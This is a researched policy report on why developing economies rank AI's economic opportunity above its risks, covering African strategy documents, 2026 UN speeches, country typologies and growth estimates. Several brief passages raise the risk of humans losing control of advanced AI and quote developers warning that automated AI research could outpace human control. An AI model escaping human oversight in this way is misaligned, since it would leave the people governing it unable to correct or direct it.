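# Developing economies and AI governance: why economic opportunity comes before risk, and what that does to global safety rules

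## The countries, the risks and the rules in question

Most governments in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia treat artificial intelligence (AI) first as a means of economic development and only second as a source of danger. In September 2026 Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the United Nations General Assembly that his country refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia" (*Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, Premium Times, 2026). Three days earlier, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which calls for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release and closer international oversight.

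Kenya and South Africa were among the signatories, so the disagreement is not simply between rich and poor countries. It also arises partly because diplomats and researchers use "developing country", "AI risk" and "safety rule" in several senses, and a claim can be true in one sense but not in another.

### Three names for overlapping groups of countries

A developing economy is a country that the World Bank classes as low-income or middle-income. The Bank sorts economies every July by gross national income per head, which is roughly the average yearly income of a country's residents. For the year to June 2027, the upper limits are $1,175 for low-income countries, $4,635 for lower-middle-income countries and $14,375 for upper-middle-income countries, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Uganda and Rwanda are low-income countries. Nigeria, Kenya, India and Pakistan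 are lower-middle-income, and Brazil, South Africa, Türkiye and China are upper-middle-income, according to *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the Bank's list kept by ACPE, an American accreditor of pharmacy schools.

Countries sometimes change group only because their statistics are revised. Jordan moved up in July 2026 after its statisticians found the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo moved up mainly because new census results cut its estimated population by 11.7%, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Neither revision made the country better able to build or regulate AI. The Bank also leaves out countries for which it lacks recent figures, as it did in 2024 with Ethiopia, which is still a developing economy on any ordinary understanding.

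"Global South" is a diplomatic term for the African, Asian, Latin American, Caribbean and Pacific states that act together in negotiations, chiefly through the Group of 77, a UN bloc that was founded in 1964 and now has more than 130 members. A state does not have to be poor to belong; the group includes Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Barbados, which the World Bank classifies as high-income.

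Some researchers prefer the term "Global Majority". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have cast as racial or ethnic minorities. Because the term is about history and power, it suits an argument about who gets to write the rules, but it has no threshold, so careful readers could disagree about whether Singapore still qualifies.

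China fits all three names awkwardly. Its income per head makes it a developing economy, and it works alongside the Group of 77 at the UN, but it also builds some of the most capable AI in the world. The World Bank also finds China hard to classify. The Bangladeshi news agency BSS, in *World Bank to phase out lending to China by 2031* (2026), put the Bank's loans to China at $750 million in 2025, down from a peak of $2.42 billion in 2017, while China was also the fifth-largest donor to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. General statements about what developing economies lack in AI therefore refer to developing economies other than China.

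The choice of term for these countries can change a result. Among the countries behind the September appeal, Kenya and South Africa meet the income test and belong to the Group of 77. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye meet only the income test, while Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates qualify only as members of the Group of 77.

### Frontier AI, its makers and its users

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, translating and answering medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models. A few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and several firms in China.

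A company first trains an AI model by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting the model to improve its output. It then runs the finished model for customers, who can use it from anywhere with an internet connection. Both stages need compute, the computing power that comes mainly from these chips in data centres. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) lists compute, energy, talent and data as the key ingredients of a frontier model, and most developing economies are short of at least one.

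The shortages are large. Okolo and Raji cite a 2024 projection that training a leading model would cost a billion dollars by 2027, more than nearly any research institution in a rich or poor country could afford. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. An estimated 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and the largest share go to the United States. In the figures that Okolo and Raji use, 27% of people in low-income countries had internet access, so these populations leave relatively little text and speech online for training, and models serve their languages and circumstances less well. Most of these numbers date from 2023 to 2025 and connectivity has been improving, but a country with its whole population online may still be far from able to train a frontier model.

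Using a frontier model is much easier than building one. A ministry, bank or clinic can pay for access to a model that runs in a data centre abroad, or download one that its developer has released openly and run it on rented machines. Developing economies are usually in this position, and *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) describes Africa as largely a consumer of frontier AI. Some countries do more than use existing models. India is developing its own and claims the right to do so as a matter of policy, and Okolo and Raji point to growing clusters of AI work in Lagos, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. Having engineers who adapt and apply models is valuable, but it does not make a city a producer of frontier AI.

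Rich countries often use AI systems built elsewhere too. The Uppsala University memo argues that mid-sized economies can either adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, or hold back and risk falling behind permanently. It proposes that these countries pool compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. That is a plausible plan for Europe, but a low-income country would have much less to contribute and would probably still face the same choice.

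### Near-term and structural risk

Near-term risk is harm from AI systems already in use, such as disinformation, fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tension. Structural risk is the slower or larger danger from more advanced AI, such as power concentrating in a few states and companies, dependence on technology that others control, or humans losing control of AI systems.

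Dependence is the easiest of these to observe. At the G7 summit in June 2026, European leaders called on the United States to share its latest models, amid concern about new American export controls, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The European Union could at least argue that sharing was in both sides' interest because their economies are interlinked. A smaller economy whose hospitals or tax office relied on the same models would have less to bargain with if a supplier's government cut off its access.

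Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in advance, and some of the warnings come from people building AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders said that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that this might speed up development beyond human ability to understand or control it. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes their statement.

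The distinction follows Iluobe and Selvan, who use "proximate" for what most people would call "near-term". They acknowledge that it is not an established division in AI safety research and that neither kind of risk ranks above the other. The two kinds also worsen each other, since a public confused by disinformation is less able to hold powerful actors to account. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A government can do something about election fakes or biased lending with its own laws and regulators and some cooperation from the platforms, but it cannot deal alone with the concentration of AI power or with an uncontrollable model trained by a foreign company.

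"Near-term" describes the systems that cause the harm, so structural risks can be immediate too. A country that moves its public services onto a foreign model this year, for example, starts to become dependent this year. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy uses "structural risks" differently, to refer to unemployment, intellectual property, gender equality and unequal access to AI. Some of these, especially job loss, count as near-term risks in Iluobe and Selvan's sense. "Structural risk" in an African policy document therefore may not refer to loss of human control.

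### What a safety norm is

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people test, report on or limit AI, whether or not any law enforces it. The loosest form is the declaration, in which governments state common aims. In November 2026 Canada and other governments committed themselves to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Governments can sign such a declaration quickly, and no court will enforce it.

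A testing standard is more specific. It sets out how to carry out a safety evaluation, a structured test of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves harmfully. It covers what to test for, who does the testing, and what result should delay a release. In practice, outsiders cannot examine a closed model properly unless the company allows it, which is why the signatories of the September appeal want "qualified evaluators" to have enough access to judge the risks.

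After a serious AI failure, the company or government that learns of it files an incident report so that others can look for the same fault. Countries that use AI but don't develop it can contribute reports too, because some failures will appear first among people whose languages or living conditions the developers never tested.

National laws are binding, and can require risk assessments, ban particular uses and fine those who disobey. The best-known model is the European Union's AI Act, which applies across its member states and sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. In December 2024, Nigeria's House of Representatives gave a second reading to four consolidated AI bills, one of which provides for risk assessment and penalties. Okolo and Raji criticise that bill for not sorting risks into levels. About 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by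 July 2025, but these documents, like the African Union's own strategy, guide officials without binding anyone.

Treaties bind the states that ratify them. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, but no AI treaty covers the whole world. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked in September 2026 for a UN convention.

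A strictly worded norm is not necessarily binding. The September appeal calls for "mandatory" testing, but nobody is obliged to follow it. A technical standard can have more effect if buyers in a large market refuse products that fail it. Counting signatures is therefore a poor way to measure how seriously a government takes safety, although it is the easiest.

### Where governments make these norms

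Governments debate AI in many forums, and the table lists the ones that matter most for developing economies. An AI safety institute, which appears in one row, is a public body that tests advanced models and advises its government on their risks.

| Forum | Founded | Who takes part | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 1945 | All 193 UN member states | None for its resolutions on AI |
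| UN Security Council | 1945 | Five permanent members and ten elected ones | Can bind all UN members on peace and security |
| AI summits | 2023 | Governments, companies and others that the host invites | None |
| International network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Governments, by agreement among the members | None |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | None |
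| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | All UN member states, with other interested groups | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China-led) | 2026 | States that join | Its own members at most |

International bodies in which every state has a seat cannot compel states to act. The Security Council can, but any of its permanent members can veto its decisions, including the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Africa has no permanent seat, and Nigeria objected to this in the same address. Under present arrangements, a binding worldwide limit on frontier AI would need the consent of the United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose from it.

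### Why opportunity comes first, and what follows

It is fairly well documented, at least for Africa, that developing economies put opportunity first. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with national strategies, and found AI presented as a tool of economic transformation in every country they examined. The reason is less clear. Iluobe and Selvan think scarcity partly explains it, since a government short of doctors and electricity may deal with those shortages first and leave AI safety until it has more money. They consider this explanation incomplete because several of the harms have already arrived, so poor countries cannot sensibly put them off, and because large technology companies help to decide which issues governments regard as urgent. More money and trained staff should change governments' priorities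 if scarcity is the main cause, but money will not be enough if governments suspect that safety rules will shut them out of the technology.

The other question is how ranking growth above risk affects a country's participation in safety norms. A government with that ranking can still sign a declaration, pass a law on deepfakes or send an official to a testing network, while one that worries a good deal about AI may stay away because it distrusts the forum or has nobody to send. It is also uncertain how much countries that build no frontier models can achieve by taking part, since the companies that would have to change their conduct are mostly in two countries. But developing economies have most of the world's people and most of the votes in the UN General Assembly, and any incident-reporting system that left them out would miss much of what goes wrong.

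## What governments say they want

Governments set out their aims for AI in national strategies and speeches. Iluobe and Selvan compared the two for Africa in mid-2026, and the UN General Assembly's debate that September adds speeches from Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Nearly all of these governments want AI for economic growth, but they disagree about international rules, and some want more of them than the United States does.

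### African strategies and speeches

The statements in the African study date from 2023 to 2026 and come from the African Union, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and Zambia. The strategies come from the same countries except Uganda, plus Benin, Egypt, Mauritania and Senegal.

Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full and graded it by hand. They decided against using software to sort the texts by topic because few African government statements deal mainly with AI, and those few vary too much in length, language and type to give stable results.

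Each strategy was judged on four points. Its tone could be enthusiastic (AI is an opportunity), instrumental (AI is a development tool that needs managing) or cautious (AI calls for restraint). Its development emphasis measured how far it presents AI as a driver of economic change and better public services. Its safety grade measured how prominent risk and governance are, and its framework depth measured whether it specifies who will carry out, monitor and enforce the plans.

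Governments can be sorted into three groups by what they say in speeches and press releases. "Development champions" talk about growth and give little attention to risk, while "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation. "Strategic balancers" have strong development ambitions but also discuss risk in some depth.

All 13 national strategies and the African Union's strategy received a high grade for their emphasis on development. Nigeria ties AI to its aim of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub, and Ethiopia wants to be a centre of excellence. Benin and Mauritania, which have much less digital capacity, write about AI in similar terms. The only lower grade for development in the study was a medium, for Morocco's speeches.

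The safety grades vary much more. In the table, a dash marks a text that the study did not cover.

| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group, by speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
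| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | – | – |
| Uganda | – | Low | Development champion |

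Of the nine countries with both a strategy and leaders' speeches to compare, four gave safety less space in the speeches. The drop is largest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber" worried him more than AI. Only South Africa gave safety more space in speeches than in its strategy.

The audience may explain part of the gap between speeches and written strategies, since a minister opening a technology fair has little reason to dwell on fraud. Another possible explanation is that officials include a chapter on risk because other countries' strategies have one, while leaders talk about what they care about. The study cannot separate these explanations, but anyone who judged Ethiopia or Nigeria by speeches alone would underestimate what their officials have written about safety.

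### Which risks the African texts cover

The AI risks that African governments discuss are mostly disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Nigeria's strategy has a formal method for assessing risks and sorts them into categories. Kenya's covers job losses, the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", a term for foreign companies taking a country's data and keeping most of the profit. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of structural risks, and in their conclusion they make the stronger claim that existing frameworks seem to ignore these risks.

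That stronger version is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition of structural risk, because Kenya's worries about platforms and data are largely about concentrated power and technological dependence. The finding is more convincing for loss of human control over advanced systems. The published tables give only one overall safety grade per country, so readers cannot check how much of Morocco's "high", for example, comes from near-term rather than structural risks.

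### How far to trust the grades

The study covers 35 documents from 11 bodies, or about three each, over a period in which AI changed enormously. With so few documents, one unusual speech could move a country from one group to another. The grades also depend on judgement, and the study reports no check on whether a second reader would give the same ones.

The paper also has small inconsistencies. The introduction refers to strategies from twelve countries, but the methods section and the table list thirteen, which is probably correct. The text also includes Ethiopia among the countries that focus on adoption and economic opportunity, although Ethiopia's strategy has a medium-high safety grade. The description fits Ethiopia's speeches better than its strategy.

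The choice of documents probably makes governments look keener on AI than they are. The study includes only speeches and statements in which AI is a central subject, and governments often make those when they have something to launch. Iluobe and Selvan also left out some material because of language and translation difficulties. The countries in the study are Africa's most active on AI, since most African states have no AI strategy. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that the other states pay even less attention to safety.

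A strategy is also a poor guide to what a government will do. Every framework except Mauritania's earned the top grade for depth, "substantive", but that grade reflects the monitoring and enforcement a document promises. In April 2026, for example, South Africa's government released a draft AI policy that provided for a national AI council, a regulator, an ombudsman, a safety research institute and an insurance fund. Cai and Guan (2026) report in *The Differentiated Global South* that the government soon withdrew the draft because it contained citations fabricated by an AI system. They also doubt that South Africa had the money or staff for all those bodies.

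None of this casts serious doubt on the finding that development comes first, because the result is the same in all 14 strategies and almost all the speeches. A different reader would probably have reached it too. The ranking of countries on safety is less reliable, and a one-grade difference between, say, Kenya and Rwanda is weak evidence of a real difference.

### The General Assembly in September 2026

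The General Assembly's yearly debate is a useful check because leaders from nearly every country speak to the same audience, and none has to mention AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) found that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier. The Digital Watch Observatory had counted 39 speeches on AI in 2023. The counts may have used different methods, but the rise is far too large for that to explain it. In 2026, more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to closing remarks by the Assembly's president reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

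Governments may mention AI to warn, to request something or to boast, so the number of mentions is weak evidence of what they want. A single quoted line can also leave out a lot, as Nigeria's speech shows. After the remark about paranoia, Vice-President Shettima compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's, and blamed much of the anxiety about AI on distrust between countries. In the passage, two short paragraphs that Premium Times printed in full, he promoted Nigeria's broadband, research institutions and young entrepreneurs, and neither asked for an international rule on AI nor rejected one.

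In the same speech, Shettima rejected what he called a "false choice" between development and climate action. He reaffirmed Nigeria's commitment to the Paris climate agreement and its plan for net-zero emissions by 2060, and asked for technology, training and finance in return. Nigeria therefore put development first and still accepted a demanding international agreement. It made no such offer on AI, but there is no comparable AI agreement for it to accept.

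Several other governments focused on access. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, made nearly the same point and supported a proposed fund for capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI itself. She also connected AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt.

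South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, likewise brought up Africa's minerals and said the continent should process more of them at home. Jahangir and Hendrix, who collected these statements, also quote him as saying that Africa "must have a stake" in shaping the rules for AI. Minerals give a few African states something the AI industry needs, which most developing economies lack. But it is unclear whether a government could trade them for a say over AI, because companies can often find other suppliers and the exporting country needs the income.

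Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued more generally that AI will affect every state, so every state should have had the chance to shape the rules. This is a demand for rules, provided that small countries help write them. It differs from a demand for technology, because a government could get all the computing power it asked for and still have no influence over how companies test their models.

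India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own AI models and decide how to use them, and promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. He also warned that misuse of AI was sharpening bias and eroding mutual respect (IANS, *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*, 2026). India's position is compatible with safety rules that each country sets for itself, but it would be harder to reconcile with an international body that could stop an Indian company from releasing a model.

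Argentina opposed regulation more plainly than any other developing economy in Jahangir and Hendrix's collection. Its president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. He argued that government control of innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. Argentina and Bangladesh both put growth first, but Bangladesh looks to other states for technology and training, while Argentina mainly wants governments not to interfere.

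Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, took the opposite position to Milei. He accused a handful of technology companies of promoting a race without ethical limits and of bypassing the UN, and said that failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On the same day, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. The positions of Brazil and the United States are the reverse of what we would see if rich countries asked for AI rules and poorer ones resisted them.

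Governments also repeatedly raised worries about power and dependence, though Iluobe and Selvan had found few such worries in Africa. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, objected to developing countries hosting data centres and giving up water, energy and land for them while others made the decisions and took most of the profit. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, feared that badly governed AI would leave developing countries dependent on foreign technologies and rules, and said that national laws alone could not regulate AI because it crosses every border. Pakistan, speaking in the Security Council the same week, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned against "gatekeeping".

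These speeches are from 2026 and mostly from outside Africa, while the African study goes back to 2023, so the two need not conflict. But they suggest that structural risk is too broad a category to describe these governments. Many already worry about who controls AI. Far fewer of the speeches in these reports discuss humans losing control of it, though Singapore's foreign minister asked for safeguards that keep people in charge of the technology.

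Some richer countries had similar concerns. South Korea's president proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits, and France's president said every region should have its own computing power and language models and be able to audit the systems it uses. Germany's foreign minister asked for common safety requirements for the most capable models.

Speeches by developing economies rarely included that German request, but governments do not list everything they support in a speech. Three days before Lamola spoke, South Africa had signed the September appeal, which asked for mandatory testing. The passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote does not indicate this.

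### Four types of country

In July 2026, Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, published the most detailed attempt to group countries by their positions on AI governance, written for the World AI Conference, a large annual event in China. They credit China with pioneering practical guidance for global AI governance, but their classification does not depend on that view.

They first rate a country's capability as low, medium or medium-high, based on its infrastructure, research, investment, skilled people and institutions. They have no "high" category because they judge that virtually no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in all these areas. They then use the government's strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships to assess what it is trying to achieve. They combine the two assessments to define four types.

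| Type | Capability | What the government mainly seeks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | AI for farming, health, schools and public services | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexible regional guidelines that bind nobody | Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Its own computing, models and rules | Brazil, Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
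| External-embedding | Weak | Ready-made rules from the European Union, UNESCO or a regional body | Caribbean and Pacific island states, Costa Rica, Uruguay |

India fits its type well. Jaishankar's speech was about national control over models, and the government has backed this with a five-year programme of about $1.25 billion and more than 38,000 specialised chips. India still depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and models, so the autonomy it claims is partly an ambition. Cai and Guan caution that countries of this type, such as India and Brazil, speak for the Global South in international meetings but also want their own industries to win. Smaller countries cannot assume that the two aims will always be compatible.

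Nigeria is a harder case because Shettima's speech is what one would expect from a development-first country, but Nigeria's strategy has one of the highest safety grades in Africa. Cai and Guan can answer that development-first governments accept that AI is dangerous in some ways, but fear that adopting expensive compliance rules too early would hold back their own companies. That is reasonable, but it makes the label a poor guide to how a government will act on safety. Kenya and Nigeria are both labelled development-first, yet only Kenya signed the September appeal.

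Barbados fits Cai and Guan's classification worst. As a Caribbean state, it falls among the countries that mostly take their rules from others. That label may well describe what Barbados can do, but its government wants a larger role. Mottley asked for a part in writing the rules, and Barbados was due to host a meeting of the UN's scientific panel on AI in November 2026. Cai and Guan would probably answer that hosting a meeting is different from having influence, though they accept that small states can set agendas on particular subjects, as Fiji does on climate.

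Cai and Guan's measure of capability also has a problem. In their own table, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam score better than Egypt on all four indicators (government readiness for AI, innovation, internet use and number of data centres), yet Egypt is in the more capable group. So is Mexico, although it ranks 77th in the world for readiness, behind Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Uruguay ranks 55th but is in the weakest group.

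Cai and Guan acknowledge that their capability ratings rest largely on estimates, and they call Uruguay a borderline case. The countries that do not fit their groups still matter, because Cai and Guan treat capability as the main explanation for what governments choose. If a country's ambition or diplomatic weight helped determine its capability group, the typology cannot show that capability produced the ambition.

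They expect developing countries to cooperate only loosely, on particular subjects such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages, and not to form a united bloc on AI. This broader conclusion doesn't depend on the boundaries between types, and the September debate supports it. Milei and Lula seem unlikely to agree on how to regulate AI companies, but both might welcome cheaper computing power.

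### Public opinion and disagreement at home

In at least some developing economies, the public seems to share the government's optimism about AI. About 80% of Indonesians view AI positively, according to figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index that Cai and Guan cite. Only China had a higher share among the countries surveyed, which puts Indonesia ahead of every rich country in the survey. Thailand also ranked near the top.

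These figures need some caution because international surveys often use online panels, which over-represent city dwellers. Cai and Guan put internet use at about 73% of the population in Indonesia, 41% in Nigeria and 35% in Kenya, so an online survey would miss about a quarter of Indonesians and nearly two-thirds of Kenyans. Those missed would be disproportionately rural and poor, and may have had little contact with AI. People who view AI favourably can also want strict rules for it.

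Some influential people reject their government's priorities for reasons that have little to do with safety. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu argued in 2025 that Africa should not even be talking about AI while it lacks widespread access to electricity (quoted in Iluobe and Selvan). He objects that AI is the wrong place to start on development, which challenges the optimists' economics.

Legislators can differ from ministers too. Members of Mexico's Senate have introduced more than 60 AI bills since 2018, but none had become law when Cai and Guan wrote. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house in March 2025. Some politicians in both countries want binding rules, but agreement has been slow.

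## The expected economic gain and what it is weighed against

All 14 African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan graded put heavy emphasis on development. How sensible that emphasis is depends partly on how much AI would add to these economies. Published estimates for Africa range from under half a percent of output to nearly a third. The higher estimates assume that governments first deal with obstacles such as unreliable electricity and skills shortages.

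### The IMF's 4% for Sub-Saharan Africa

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years in a high-adoption scenario, but 0.4% under present conditions.

Both figures come from a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu used for the United States. For each sector of the economy, the IMF team multiplied the share of tasks that AI can affect (exposure) by the share of workers or firms that use it (adoption) and by the labour cost it saves them. They then weighted each sector by its output and added up the results:

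productivity gain = sum over all sectors of (weight × exposure × adoption × saving)

Suppose that AI can affect 30% of the tasks in a sector, 10% of firms use it, and it cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 30%. The sector's productivity then rises by 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.9%. If adoption tripled, the gain would triple too. Because the method multiplies the three quantities, a very low value for any of them keeps the gain small, however capable the AI is.

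In sub-Saharan Africa, exposure and adoption are both low. About four-fifths of jobs involve little that AI can currently do, and the adoption rate, which the team inferred largely from activity on Windows computers, is below 10%. Productivity therefore rises by only 0.2% over the decade, compared with about 1% in Europe and the Americas. The team assumed investment would grow in line with productivity, which brings the gain in output to 0.4%.

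The 4% adds several more favourable assumptions to this starting point:

| Step | Percentage points of output over ten years |
|---|---|
| Productivity gain under present conditions | 0.2 |
| AI becomes useful in more sectors | 0.3 |
| Adoption rises towards the level of richer regions | 0.8 |
| AI raises productivity in farming | 0.8 |
| Extra investment follows | 1.9 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Nearly half of the total is investment that is assumed to follow. This is probably the least certain part, because African start-ups raised only about $2.2 billion of venture capital in 2024, about 84% of which went to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

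The farming step assumes that AI can help with work the method normally treats as barely exposed to it. Schindler and colleagues argue that farmers lose output because they lack information about weather, pests and prices, and that AI can supply it by text message. They cite a study in which farmers who used an AI advisory service had 16.6% higher yields and 23% higher incomes than a matched group over one season. Matching is weaker evidence than random assignment because the farmers who sign up may already be more ambitious. One season is also too short to show how the advice works in a drought.

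The calculation also leaves out effects that pass between sectors, such as shifts in prices and wages. A separate IMF analysis estimated these at about −0.1 percentage points a year, which the team considers limited. But the high-adoption scenario adds only about 0.4 points a year, so that loss would remove about a quarter of the gain.

The estimates could also be too low. They exclude new products and scientific discoveries, and they are based on savings of about 30% on each task, while savings for programmers were nearly 60% in some newer studies. Forecasters who assume AI won't improve will probably underestimate what it can do. They may still be right about the obstacles, since around half of the region's people have no reliable power and only 38% of Africans used the internet in 2024.

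### The World Bank's century in a decade

In an August 2026 press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, the World Bank said AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It said this would depend on governments quickly closing the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

The claim is narrower in the foreword to the full study, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). There, the century refers to bringing medical, legal, educational and farming advice to people who lack it. The century seems to be a figure of speech rather than a calculation. Training enough doctors and teachers can take generations, and AI might spread some of their knowledge much sooner.

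The Bank does forecast growth, but its forecast is far more modest. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises developing economies' potential growth, the rate they can sustain, from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. If the extra 0.8 points lasted ten years, output would end up about 8% higher. Advanced economies' potential growth would rise from 1.2% to 3.6%. Developing economies' lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.3, so they would catch up with rich countries more slowly than without AI.

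Other economists at the Bank are particularly worried about the poorest countries, which have heavy debts, weak investment and little capacity to build the infrastructure AI needs, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

A report commissioned by the African Development Bank estimated a much larger gain for Africa of $1 trillion by 2035, nearly a third of the continent's current annual output, according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). The IMF's 4% leaves out North Africa and uses a different baseline, but those differences are unlikely to explain a roughly eightfold gap. The IMF's range is the better guide for a finance ministry, which can put its country's adoption rate into the formula to estimate its own gain.

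### Which jobs AI is likely to change

Poor countries have fewer office workers, so AI threatens fewer of their jobs. The World Bank gives these estimates for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code:

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate the job | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could make the worker more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

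On these figures, developing economies face about a third of the risk and could have most of the benefit. Schindler and colleagues found a less favorable balance in Sub-Saharan Africa, where they classed about 13% of jobs as at risk of replacement and almost 10% as likely to benefit. Some of the difference must come from method, because the IMF team divided occupations at the median of an exposure score and the World Bank used a different index. The IMF team also warned that an occupation may involve different tasks in different countries. The claim that AI will mostly help workers in poor countries is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

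AI use also varies more between countries than exposure does. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use it as those in low-income countries, but exposure was only about three times as high, so the mix of jobs explains only a small part of the gap.

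A joint World Bank and International Labour Organization study of 135 countries suggests that developing economies may feel the disruption from generative AI before the gains, partly because their digital infrastructure is weak, according to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*.

### Field trials in schools, clinics and small businesses

Trials show more directly whether AI can help people who are short of teachers, doctors or business advice. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which secondary school students had six weeks of tutoring with a chatbot. According to figures collected by the World Bank, scores on the main test rose by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 62% of the class. Scores on the ordinary end-of-term exam rose by 0.21 standard deviations.

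Schindler and colleagues describe the Nigerian result as roughly two years of schooling. The World Bank usually equates one standard deviation with at least 4.7 years, which would make the result about a year and a half, or one year on the examination. Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in Ghana use by text message, had a larger measured effect than the Nigerian programme, at 0.36 standard deviations, yet the Bank credits it with nearly a full year of learning, for as little as $5 per student. These conversions are too inconsistent to compare programmes. They also sound impressive partly because students in many of these schools learn little in an ordinary year.

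The results from Nigeria and Ghana are among the better ones. Burneo and colleagues (2026), whose synthesis the Bank uses, combined six randomised studies from five countries and found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from about 30 sessions. In a Turkish trial, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot and then lost access to it did worse than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards reduced this harm. The Bank cautions that the published results of small pilots may overstate the average effect.

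Korom and colleagues studied AI decision support for clinic staff in Kenya across nearly 40,000 patient visits. According to Schindler and colleagues, diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. These are relative reductions, so a clinic that made diagnostic errors in 10 of every 100 visits would make them in about 8.4 with the tool. That would be a worthwhile improvement for a cheap tool, but fewer errors may not make patients healthier, for example if they can't afford the right drug.

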